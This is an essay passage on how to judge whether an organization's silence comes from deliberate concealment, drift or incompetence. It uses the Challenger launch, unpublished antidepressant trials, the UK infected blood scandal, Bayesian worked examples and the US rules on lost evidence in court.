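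The 10 per cent figure also depends on using the detection rate for accounting problems for securities fraud in general. They estimated a rate of 0.47 for securities fraud, which would make the total about 7 per cent. They prefer the lower accounting rate because new auditors would seldom discover something like price fixing. That is reasonable, but the headline figure therefore depends on a judgment as well as on the comparison.

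The study gives some idea of how much the missing cases might affect Grimes's estimates. If secrets like PRISM had a one-in-three chance of coming out within six years, instead of the one-in-two chance he assumed, his *p* would fall from about 4.1 to 2.3 in a million, a small change next to the 60-fold gap between his highest and lowest estimates. But company frauds may be easier or harder to hide than government programs, and Dyck and colleagues don't estimate how many people knew about each fraud.

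They also say they use the word "fraud" loosely. In law, fraud requires a misrepresentation that matters and an intent to deceive. The companies settled these cases before any verdict, so no court decided whether anyone had meant to mislead investors. The 10 per cent therefore counts alleged frauds, some of which may have been mistakes. A company that misread an accounting rule and paid $3 million to end a lawsuit could count the same as one that hid its losses on purpose.

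## How the same silence arises without a plan

Some of the companies that Dyck and colleagues counted as fraudulent may have misled investors by mistake. An organization can also leave the public ignorant of something its own people know without any of them intending to.

### Bad news on its way up

Suppose an inspector finds a fault, and the news has to pass through five levels of managers to reach the head of the firm. Each manager passes on bad news with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. The chance that it reaches the head is

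0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The first manager withholds 30 of every 100 faults, the next withholds 21, and the three above them withhold about 15, 10 and 7, so the head hears about 17. No single manager withholds all the missing faults, and each can truthfully say that she passes on most of what she hears.

The managers may have different reasons for staying silent. One thinks the fault is minor, another wants to repair it before mentioning it, and a third remembers a colleague who lost a promotion after reporting something similar. A manager who hides a fault so that her boss won't cut her budget is strategically concealing it from him. But if none of the managers is thinking about the customers or the regulator, their silence towards these outsiders comes from incentive drift, or from incompetence where a manager misjudged the fault.

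The head learns very little from hearing nothing. If she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault, silence should lower her estimate only to about 8.5 per cent. If she believes that her managers report everything, she will wrongly take the silence as proof that all is well.

The 17 per cent figure holds only if the managers decide independently. If they all agreed about which faults matter, any fault that got past the first manager would get past the rest, and the head would hear about 70 faults in 100. Adding a second reporting route of the same length raises the chance that the head hears about a fault from 17 to 31 per cent if the managers on it also decide independently, but adds nothing if they would stop the same faults.

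### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Hond (2025) recounts the decision to launch in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold could harm the O-rings, the rubber seals between the boosters' segments, and advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

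The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from NASA's own documents that managers had followed the rules when they decided to launch Challenger, as she describes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She had expected to confirm the usual explanation, that they had gambled because the shuttle program depended on fees for launching commercial satellites and so needed frequent flights. A presidential commission had also concluded that managers broke the rules for passing safety concerns up the hierarchy.

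In her account, the trouble began almost ten years earlier. Boosters sometimes came back damaged. Each time, the engineers and managers responsible for them treated the damage as a new risk, found a local cause, fixed it, and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Most flights showed no damage, and the damage got worse in small steps, so no single flight looked like a clear warning. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

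She then explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. An organization's structure and its relations with regulators make it hard to know what is going on inside it, which she calls structural secrecy. Departments, ranks and distance separate people who know different things, and specialists use language that others can't follow. Rules that send every document to everyone produce more paper than anyone reads.

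NASA had tried to prevent this by having people from outside each working group check its analysis for flaws before every launch. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers had too much to read, so they relied on briefings from the groups they were checking. The booster group told them that the risk was acceptable and supported this with data. In the example of the five managers, bad news stopped on the way up, whereas the booster group had already turned its bad news into reassurance, which was then passed on unchanged.

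When different people hold different signs of a danger, it can stay hidden even if everyone reasons well. Suppose the odds of a serious fault are 1 to 99, and three departments each hold one independent sign that is five times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it doesn't. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance of a fault at about 5 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for someone who sees all three.

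*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, by the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998), criticizes Vaughan's account for making the disaster sound like a routine mistake. NASA had chosen the booster design that ranked last of four for engineering, and Vaughan's own book says that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system. Management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, calculated 1 in 100 from past flights. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known that the engineers opposed it.

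Most of this bears more on blame than on secrecy. Officials who cut safety staff to save money make warnings easier to miss, but they aren't trying to keep anyone ignorant. The testimony is more relevant because it suggests that the middle managers' silence changed the decision, although senior managers had an incentive to say so after a disaster. It doesn't show why the middle managers kept quiet. Vaughan's finding that they broke no rules removes the main evidence that they hid the problem on purpose, but it doesn't settle the matter, since someone can follow the reporting rules and be glad that they don't require him to mention an argument.

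Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. Only two showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed the costs and benefits. People who plan misconduct carefully may also avoid leaving such signs, so two is probably a minimum.

### Trials that doctors never read about

Rewards can produce silence across a whole profession. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report their results, but doctors mostly learn about trials from journals. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence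 on apparent efficacy*, did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs: positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Older drugs: questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Older drugs: negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Newer drugs: positive | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
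| Newer drugs: not positive | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

A doctor who read every article on the older drugs would have found 48 of 51 trials, or 94 per cent, reported as positive. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51 per cent. Each of the older drugs beat a placebo, but the average benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. For the newer drugs, publication inflated the benefit by about half as much.

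Of the 23 older unpublished trials, 22 had failed to give a positive result. Anyone who knew that a trial existed but couldn't find it in a journal could therefore guess how it had turned out, but not why it was missing. In 2008, Turner and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them. Failed trials would go unpublished whether a company held them back so that doctors would keep prescribing the drug, or researchers with dull results moved on to work that editors would like better.

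Neglect doesn't explain the 11 older trials that were published as successes, because somebody had to choose which result to emphasize. In nine of them, the authors left out the result on the measure they had agreed with the FDA, and in the other two they gave it less prominence than a better one. But they may have made that choice to get the paper accepted, or because they thought the other measure was more informative.

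Five of the six unpublished newer trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Both of its successful trials appeared in journals, but none of its five failed ones did. All five failed trials of two other drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, were published. Journals were evidently willing to print failures, so the difference probably lay with the companies. That doesn't show that anyone wanted to mislead doctors, since a company might simply not want to pay to write up old failures. Only its internal documents could show which it was.

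Several small losses can add up, as they did with the five managers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 older and newer trials, 52 of which the FDA considered negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of those 52, ten of them as positive. Of the other 15, five had an abstract concluding that the drug worked. So at most ten of the 52, about 19 per cent, would have looked like failures to someone who read only the abstracts.

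Turner and colleagues found in 2022 that honest reporting of failed trials had risen from 11 to 47 per cent. (The 11 per cent is 4 of 37 trials, while the 2008 paper has 3 of 36.) They think new rules played a major role. In 2004 leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. The improvement doesn't show whether the earlier silence was intentional, because such rules discourage deliberate withholding and also prompt careless researchers to report.

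### A cover-up without a plot

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, Britain's National Health Service infected tens of thousands of patients with hepatitis or HIV through blood and blood products. More than 3,000 people died as a result. For decades, governments said that patients had received the best available treatment, and they refused to hold a public inquiry until 2017. The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded in its 2024 report that there had been a cover-up, but not by "a handful of people plotting in an orchestrated conspiracy to mislead".

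The Inquiry's chair preferred the phrase "hiding the truth", which covers half-truths and failures to tell people what they had a right to know. By the chair's account, ministers and officials assumed from the start, without listening to patients, that nobody had done anything wrong. Officials then wrote this into "lines to take", the standard answers that ministers give to questions. One line was that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS, which was accurate at first but misleading. Later officials repeated the lines they inherited. The chair attributed the silence partly to "the inertia of groupthink", or accepting a group's shared view without testing it, and partly to instinctive defensiveness, "to save face and to save expense".

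Professor Allan Jacobs, head of haematology in Cardiff, seems to have become concerned towards the end of 1982 that blood might transmit the cause of AIDS. He discussed this with the journalist Susan Douglas but asked her not to name him because it would cause him "major problems". In May 1983 she reported that a haemophilia patient in Cardiff had developed AIDS after treatment with American blood products. Two leading specialists objected to the coverage, one by complaining to the Press Council, which later called the headline unacceptably sensational. The Inquiry saw a desire to control what patients heard, but no conspiracy. Any doctor who followed the affair would have learned that speaking out was unpleasant.

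Some of the concealment was deliberate, however, though the Inquiry found many separate intentions rather than a single plan. In 1985 a doctor persuaded Lesley McEvoy to accept a transfusion by showing her bags of blood labeled "heat treated". Blood can't be heat treated, so the Inquiry concluded that somebody had prepared the labels to support a lie. The transfusion gave her hepatitis C. The Inquiry also found that someone had deliberately destroyed relevant government documents, and that successive governments refused an inquiry partly because they didn't want to pay compensation or have anyone examine their decisions. Refusing for those reasons was strategic, because the aim was to prevent what outsiders would do if the facts came out.

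The Inquiry's failure to find a plot is weak evidence against one, because officials had lost or destroyed files and many witnesses had died. The length of the silence is a better reason to doubt a plot. Plotters would have had to recruit each new set of ministers and officials, and Keeley's argument about inquiries that keep finding nothing applies here too, since people would have had to keep refusing to leak for decades. Groupthink could have sustained the silence without anyone being recruited. Andy Burnham, a former health secretary, told the Inquiry that fear of the cost explained every response, but the chair thought the motives were more mixed.

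The Infected Blood Inquiry named institutional defensiveness as one of its six main themes and criticized governments for doing little about groupthink and not checking whether anything had changed. One chapter of the UK Government's (2025) response covers the inquiry's recommendation to end the defensive culture in the civil service and government.

### When a benefit explains a silence

Inflated results presumably helped to sell antidepressants, and silence about infected blood saved governments money for years. These benefits do not by themselves explain the silences. An explanation also has to show how the benefit led to the silence, either because somebody withheld information in order to benefit or through some other mechanism.

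Around 1980 the philosopher Jon Elster set out five conditions for explaining a pattern of behavior by its function, meaning the benefit it brings to some group:

1. The benefit is an effect of the pattern.
2. It is good for the group.
3. The people who produce the pattern don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't recognize that the pattern causes the benefit.
5. The benefit keeps the pattern going, through a causal loop that passes through the group.

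Elster complained that social scientists often point out a benefit and take the loop for granted.

An invented example meets all five conditions. Suppose that, out of habit, half of the drug industry writes up every trial and the other half writes up only successes. Published successes sell drugs, so the companies that publish only successes grow by 10 per cent a year and the others by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the faster-growing companies make up 72 per cent of the industry, although no company has changed its habits or knows why it is growing.

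Turner and colleagues didn't study whether the companies that published selectively grew faster, so their data fit this story without confirming it. They also point out that drug companies often have publication strategies. A company with a strategy presumably knows what a good article does for sales, so its intentions explain the silence without Elster's loop. Academic researchers may fit the conditions better. Those who publish striking results get jobs and train students, who may copy their habits without considering the effect on doctors.

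At NASA, silence about the boosters lasted mainly because the group working on them believed they were safe. Each shuttle that came home safely strengthened that belief and gave the group less reason to raise an alarm. Its members would have believed the same even if outsiders had known everything they knew. Silence also helped keep flights on schedule, and that benefit played some part, because cost and schedule discouraged the group from stopping flights for more tests.

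### When drift becomes design

Suppose a manager at one of the invented drug companies works out why her company is growing. Elster's explanation no longer fits that company, because someone there recognizes the benefit. If she keeps the old habit so that doctors will go on overrating the drug, the silence becomes strategic. The same was true of the printer who noticed that the others were holding back the news of peace and then joined them for his cousin's sake.

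Knowing about the silence isn't enough to make it deliberate. Suppose the head of a firm learns that only 17 per cent of faults reach her. A hotline would cost $1 million a year and prevent accidents that cost the firm $2 million, but it would also reveal faults to the regulator, who would impose $5 million in fines. If she rejects the hotline, she does so because of the fines, and she is deliberately keeping the regulator ignorant. If the hotline cost $3 million, she would reject it even without the fines. She might be pleased that the regulator doesn't know about the faults, but that wouldn't be why she rejected the hotline.

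Silence about a pattern is strategic only if the person who notices it can also change it. A clerk who notices it but says nothing for fear of losing his job is responding to the same incentives as everyone else. A manager who suspects a pattern and avoids confirming it is practicing deliberate ignorance, which is strategic if she does it to keep outsiders from finding out.

Once researchers have documented a pattern of withholding, drift becomes a less likely explanation for later cases. Since 2008 it has been hard for an antidepressant maker not to know that leaving failed trials unpublished makes its drug look better. A company that still leaves them unpublished may have some other reason, but it can't easily claim it never considered the effect.

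People can also fall back into a pattern they know about. In 2003 foam from a fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, and NASA managers refused. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven people. Vaughan joined the board that investigated the accident, and its findings resembled those on *Challenger*. She told Hond that at a NASA lunch afterward, a woman in tears said to her, "I can't believe we did this again." Someone who had kept the pattern going on purpose would have had no reason to be surprised. One person's reaction is weak evidence about a whole agency, but it fits drift better than a deliberate plan.

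## What a silence is evidence of

Few outsiders hear what insiders say to each other afterward, as Vaughan did at NASA. Most have only the silence and a few facts around it, and a competent concealer makes his silence look like ignorance. Texas Gulf stopped drilling after it found ore, as it would have if it had found nothing. A seller who knows his lamp is bad behaves like one who has never tested it. If an ignorant person would be just as likely to stay silent as a concealer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the silence is not evidence for either explanation.

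Suppose one neighbor of a chemical plant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the owners are hiding a leak, and another thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If the owners would say nothing whether or not there was a leak, a year of silence should change neither estimate. The neighbors may argue about what the silence means, but their disagreement comes entirely from what they believed beforehand.

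Concealment and ignorance look the same only on the facts seen so far. Imitating ignorance limits what a concealer can do, since a company can't mine its ore while pretending to have none. An outsider can therefore look for some part of ignorant behavior that the concealer couldn't imitate or didn't bother to.

It is often easier to work out what someone is hiding than why. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models listeners who hear only selected truths. In its example, an investigator paid by a drug company reports that some patients improved and leaves out that most did not. A listener who assumes that speakers want to inform her learns quickly from helpful speakers but is easy to mislead. A vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said and gets closer to the truth, though more slowly. She can reason that if most patients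 had improved, the investigator would have said so. But she still doesn't know whether he left out the bad news to sell the drug or because journals prefer good news.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a resident asks an inspection agency for its reports on the chemical plants in her district, and some are missing. If the cause is design, someone at the agency is withholding unfavorable reports because of what the public would do if it saw them. If the cause is drift, inspectors who file unfavorable reports get only arguments and extra work, so those reports tend not to get finished. If the cause is incompetence, the agency is careless with its files.

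She starts with probabilities of 10 per cent for design, 40 for drift and 50 for incompetence. All the numbers in the example are invented. Grabosky found signs of careful calculation in two of 17 cases of official misconduct, which is close to her 10 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because misconduct and missing files are different things.

For each new fact, she estimates how likely it is under each explanation and applies Bayes' rule. For the missing reports, multiplying each explanation's probability by this likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. These add up to 0.38, so the probability of design is 0.08 ÷ 0.38, or 21 per cent.

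| What she learns | Likelihood under design, drift, incompetence | Design | Drift | Incompetence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Some reports are missing | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| Only unfavorable reports are missing | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| A written instruction to keep such reports out of the files | 0.3, 0.01, 0.001 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

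The gap in the files doubles the probability of design, but most of that increase comes from a lower probability of incompetence. The gap is only 1.6 times as likely under design as under drift.

She uses copies that the plants kept to learn which reports are missing. If half of all the reports are unfavorable and a careless clerk loses three at random, the chance that all three are unfavorable is about one in eight, close to the 0.1 in the table. A longer list of missing reports can be much stronger evidence. Of the 74 older antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues traced, 36 had not succeeded, and 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were among those 36. If trials had gone unpublished at random, the probability of a split at least that lopsided would be less than one in 50 million.

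Selectivity therefore rules out incompetence but not drift, as with the unpublished trials. In the table, drift remains the most probable explanation even after the resident learns that only unfavorable reports are missing.

The written instruction changes that because it is 30 times as likely under design as under drift. She puts its probability under design at only 0.3 because most concealers would not write it down, or would not let her find it. She puts its probability under drift at 0.01 because a tired supervisor might have told the staff to stop filing reports that lead to complaints.

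A resident who started with 1 per cent for design, 45 for drift and 54 for incompetence would reach only 61 per cent for design after the same three discoveries. The two residents could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the agency because they started with different views of how common such schemes are.

She also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If five reports disappeared because one box was lost in an office move, their disappearance is one piece of evidence. Treating them as five separate losses would multiply the odds of design over incompetence by 4⁵, or about 1,000, when the odds should rise only fourfold.

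### What separates design from drift

To tell whether a silence is strategic, she needs facts that are much more likely if somebody cares what outsiders will do than if people are only avoiding trouble for themselves.

One such fact is effort spent on hiding. Drift mostly consists of leaving things undone, so it doesn't explain why Texas Gulf drilled a barren hole away from its ore, or why somebody labeled bags of blood "heat treated". *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) notes that people often treat a cover story as the most damning evidence of a conspiracy, because someone took such pains to invent it. That is reasonable if the person telling the story knew it was false. But officials also give false explanations because they are mistaken or are repeating what their predecessors said.

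Effort to conceal something also doesn't show what is being hidden. Keeley describes, without endorsing, a popular theory about the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. The theory is that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms was watching the bombers, bungled its plan to stop them at the last moment, and let one of them take the blame to hide its failure. Even proof that the bureau had covered something up would not show that it wanted the bombing, because it could have been hiding its own incompetence.

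Private statements that contradict public ones are often better evidence. If a manager writes to a colleague that a valve is dangerous and tells the public that it is safe, he can't have been ignorant of the danger. The contradiction proves much less when the statements come from different people, because the engineer who wrote the memo and the press officer who wrote the announcement may never have spoken. A contradiction also doesn't always reveal a motive. Professor Jacobs in Cardiff would discuss blood products with a journalist only if she didn't name him. He seems to have been protecting his own position, which fits drift better than a wish to keep patients ignorant.

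The third kind of evidence is a silence that changes with the audience or the stakes. If the agency can find its reports for an insurance company but not for residents, it hasn't lost them. But the rewards for disclosing also differ between audiences. The maker of vilazodone reported its failed trials to the FDA because the law required it to, but nothing required it to write articles about them.

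A silence is stronger evidence of design when it coincides with outsiders' ability to use the information. Suppose the missing reports all come from years when a plant's license was up for renewal and residents could object. The resident might put the chance of that pattern at 0.6 under design, 0.1 under drift and 0.05 under incompetence. Combined with the selective gap, and without any written instruction, the pattern would raise her probability of design from 36 to about 78 per cent. She would first have to check that inspectors weren't just busier in renewal years.

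All of this evidence is more likely to expose clumsy concealers than careful ones. A company head who rejects a hotline because it would lead to fines makes no visible effort to hide anything and need never write down her reason. The best evidence is also usually in files that the suspected concealer controls. Innocent people hide things too, out of embarrassment or to protect someone's privacy, so even proof that someone tried to hide something leaves some doubt about why.

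### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the resident looks for a written instruction and doesn't find one. Before the search, she puts design at 36 per cent and the chance of finding an instruction at about 11 per cent. If she finds one, design rises to 95 per cent. Since her current estimate must be the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, it has to fall if she finds nothing:

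0.36 ≈ 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.28

So an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of design to 28 per cent. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives the general rule that if seeing something would make a hypothesis more probable, failing to see it must make the hypothesis less probable. The popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally.

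It is often nearly right, though. In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to examine the slogan, with missing fossils as his main example. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the view that they share an ancestor, then not finding one must count against it. But suppose that even if they do share an ancestor, the chance of anyone having found such a fossil is only one in a thousand. Not finding one then has a likelihood of 0.999 if they share an ancestor and 1 if they don't, so it is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

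How much an unsuccessful search matters depends on how likely it was to find evidence if there was any. The resident's search had a 30 per cent chance of finding an instruction if there was a design. If a court had ordered the agency to hand over all its correspondence, that chance might have been 90 per cent, and finding nothing would have lowered the probability of design from 36 to about 5 per cent. An official who announces that there is "no evidence" of concealment should therefore also say where people looked.

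In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that an absence counts as evidence only when people strongly expected to find something. Geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find any particular trace, yet they use absences as evidence. Brewer thinks this is justified because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. For the resident, this would mean finding out whether the agency kept such reports, for how long, and who else received them. This seems to complement the calculation, because her likelihoods depend on those answers.

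### Missing evidence as support

Some people treat a failed search for evidence of a theory as support for it. In February 1942, soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because he thought saboteurs were waiting for a chosen date. That year the government began forcing more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent into camps.

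The winter would have been quiet whether there was a plot to wait or no plot at all. The quiet should have made a plot seem less likely overall, because it ruled out plots to act at once. If Warren had started by giving a plot a 10 per cent chance, split evenly between immediate sabotage and waiting, the quiet should have lowered his estimate to about 5 per cent.

Sunstein and Vermeule argue in *Conspiracy Theories* (2008) that conspiracy theories have a "self-sealing quality", because believers may take an attempt to refute the theory as further proof. Napolitano, in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (2021), regards this as a central characteristic of conspiracy theories, whose defenders find a way to dismiss any evidence against them. That probably overstates how believers behave. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that short conversations with a chatbot that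 presented counter-evidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted.

Keeley is more sympathetic to the reasoning itself. Neutrinos are merely hard to detect, whereas conspirators may be working against the people investigating them. Richard Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigation, and Oliver North obstructed the investigation of the secret funding of Nicaraguan rebels. Investigators who gave up whenever the evidence went against them might never have exposed either scheme. Keeley thinks the fault of a bad conspiracy theory is that believers have to distrust more and more people to maintain it.

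Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a plot, and that an official inquiry would expose nine plots in ten. Before the inquiry, there is a 1 per cent chance of a plot that could deceive it and a 90 per cent chance of no plot. If the inquiry finds nothing, only those two possibilities remain, so the chance of a plot falls to about 1.1 per cent. Suppose a newspaper then investigates independently and would expose nine in ten of the remaining plots. If it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A believer can always say that the plotters deceived the newspaper too, but a plot able to deceive both had only a 0.1 per cent chance from the start.

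If the officials running the inquiry had deceived people before, perhaps half of all plots could get past it, and finding nothing would lower the 10 per cent only to about 5. How much distrust is reasonable therefore depends on the record of the institutions involved. Keeley's extreme case of distrust is Holocaust denial. Following the writer Robert Anton Wilson, he points out that conspirators who could invent six million deaths could deceive us about anything, so a denier would have no good reason to believe that the Second World War happened.

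Keeley also warns against being impressed by a theory that accounts for every oddity. Conspiracy theorists in the Oklahoma City case asked why Timothy McVeigh, later convicted of the bombing, drove away in a car without license plates. A theory that the authorities framed him explains this, whereas on the official account it was just stupid. But some reports about any event are false, and people do stupid things, so even the correct account won't explain everything that was reported. Deliberate concealment can explain any missing file, so its ability to explain a particular one is very weak evidence for it.

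### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is a rule of thumb against assuming design: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) examine whether this is good advice. They apply it only to errors that either malice or stupidity could plausibly explain. They count any moral defect as malice, including prejudice and unwarranted self-interest. Stupidity covers any defect in what people know or how they think, including bad information that would mislead a good reasoner.

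The case for the razor is that people are too quick to see bad motives. Ballantyne and Ditto cite a 2005 study by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, who found that people tend to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents, especially when they feel strongly about the issue. In 2020 Joel Walmsley and Cathal O'Madagain reported that people who know someone has both a good and a bad motive usually expect the bad one to prevail. A rule that pushes the other way could make such judgments more accurate.

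But Ballantyne and Ditto object that the razor improves accuracy across all kinds of cases only if stupidity is the more common cause, and they find no good reason to believe it always is. In many disputes, one side hasn't made an error. Pol Pot's crimes in Cambodia came from malice. When Nixon sent burglars to the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the order was plausibly both wicked and stupid.

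The razor amounts to starting the resident's calculation with a low probability of design. That probability should depend on how common design is in cases like hers, which differs between a lost parcel and an industry with a long record of fraud. Even a real bias toward seeing malice doesn't justify the word "never". If malice is present in 40 per cent of cases, someone who sees it in 60 per cent overestimates by 20 points, while someone who follows the razor and sees it in none underestimates by 40.

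People can also exploit the razor by pretending to be incompetent. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest that it invites a cynical counterpart, "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice". Suppose 20 of every 100 firms that lose their records did it on purpose and the other 80 were careless. If a regulator forgives every firm that pleads confusion, all 100 will plead it. The plea then carries no information, and the regulator lets off the 20 firms that did it on purpose.

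Drift also doesn't fit well into a choice between malice and stupidity. An inspector who abandons a bad report to avoid an argument isn't confused, and she has no wish to keep residents ignorant, although her self-interest may count as malice on Ballantyne and Ditto's broad reading. Yet drift was the most probable explanation of the missing reports until the written instruction turned up.

Ballantyne and Ditto distinguish between mistaking stupidity for malice, which can cause needless conflict, and mistaking malice for stupidity, which lets bad actors exploit us. They conclude that no fixed rule can balance these errors, because their costs vary with the situation. Let *a* be the cost of acting on a false suspicion and *b* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of design is above

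a ÷ (a + b)

Publicly accusing an innocent official might do nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one, so the resident should be at least 90 per cent sure before accusing anyone. An independent audit does little harm if the agency is innocent. If missing deliberate concealment would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary audit, a 10 per cent probability is enough to justify asking for one. At 36 per cent, she should ask for the audit but not make a public accusation.

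### Missing evidence in court

When a party to a lawsuit loses evidence it had a duty to keep, a judge may tell the jury it can assume the evidence would have hurt that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. American federal courts used to disagree about whether a careless loss was enough to justify it. In 2015 an amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled the question for electronic records.

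*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, explains how the amended rule works. It applies when a party loses a record it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may take measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear how the record was lost. The judge needs proof of an "intent to deprive" the other side of the information before presuming that the record was unfavorable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against the party that lost the record.

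The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how hard it can be to prove that intent. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, alleging that they used excessive force when arresting him in 2016. He said that an officer tased him twice in the lower back while he lay face down and helpless. The officer, Trevor Goff, testified that he first fired from about ten feet away while Hoffer was struggling with two other officers, then pressed the taser against Hoffer's back when he seemed to be getting up to flee. Each use should have produced a video, but Goff had seen only the second video and said that the first "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station another officer, holding a USB drive, told Goff that it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did.

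The trial judge refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. The taser's log recorded only one use during the arrest, so the first video might never have existed. Goff didn't seem to know how the police stored their videos, and the judge had expressed doubts about the girlfriend because of her relationship with Hoffer. The officers also testified about the first use, which would be surprising if they had wanted to hide it. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the judge's refusal.

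The judge's argument about the testimony resembles the test of whether anyone put effort into hiding something, but it seems weak here. Both sides agreed that Goff had used the taser twice, but they disagreed about what Hoffer was doing the first time, which the missing video might have shown. An officer could admit to firing and still want to hide what Hoffer was doing. The doubt about whether the video existed is a better reason. The resident's calculation left out this kind of possibility by assuming that somebody had written the reports.

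According to the Second Circuit, the committee behind the amendment reasoned that losing evidence through negligence, even gross negligence, doesn't logically support the inference that the evidence was unfavorable. That is true if records are lost at random, since helpful ones are then as likely to be lost as harmful ones. But people tend to take better care of records that help them. Suppose a careless company loses 10 per cent of the videos that would help it in court and 30 per cent of those that would hurt it. If a video was equally likely to help or hurt, then once it is lost there is a 75 per cent chance that it would have hurt, even though the company didn't intend to deprive anyone of it.

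A judge who thought design 36 per cent likely and drift 59 per cent likely would therefore have to refuse the instruction, even though the missing records were probably unfavorable under either explanation. The requirement makes more sense as a limit on punishment. Allman (2024) argues that courts need it where there is a plausible risk of overreacting to negligence. Jurors can still draw their own conclusions, and the judge told Hoffer's lawyer she could discuss the missing video in her closing argument.

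The amendment didn't change the law on physical evidence. The Second Circuit kept its older standard for evidence that isn't electronic, under which negligence can be enough for an adverse inference. A police department in New York might face one for carelessly losing a paper log but not for carelessly losing a video. Judges also sometimes act out of fairness, without inferring anything. *Rule 37(e)* describes a lawsuit against General Motors over a car that the plaintiff had failed to preserve, perhaps through negligence. The court dismissed the lawsuit because the company could not examine the car to defend itself.

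Paul, Weiss' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Sanction for Text Message Spoliation* reports that in 2024 the court noted that intent can rarely be shown directly and allowed judges to rely on circumstantial evidence. It upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit whose plaintiff had deleted text messages and cooperated when her witnesses deleted theirs. *Rule 37(e)* suggests another sign of intent. If a company knows that some other rule requires it to keep certain records, and it usually does so, its failure to keep the one that matters in a lawsuit looks deliberate.

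An adverse inference does little by itself to stop people from destroying evidence. Suppose a video would certainly cost a company a $1 million lawsuit, and without it the company has a 40 per cent chance of losing. If the company destroys the video and the judge finds intent, the jury presumes the worst and the company pays the $1 million it would have paid anyway. If the judge has a 30 per cent chance of finding intent, destroying the video costs the company an average of

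0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $580,000

It saves $420,000 on average, so it would keep the video only if being caught carried a further penalty of more than $1.4 million. The saving grows as intent becomes harder to prove. The Second Circuit gave a related reason for requiring only that intent be more likely than not, instead of "clear and convincing" evidence. It warned that too strict a standard could defeat the purpose of preventing and punishing the destruction of evidence.

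## Three cases that investigators had to decide

The resident with the missing reports had to guess how likely each fact was under each explanation. Investigators of Volkswagen, General Motors and Iraq eventually obtained internal records, so we can check how accurately the outside evidence had indicated what was true.

### Cars that recognized a test

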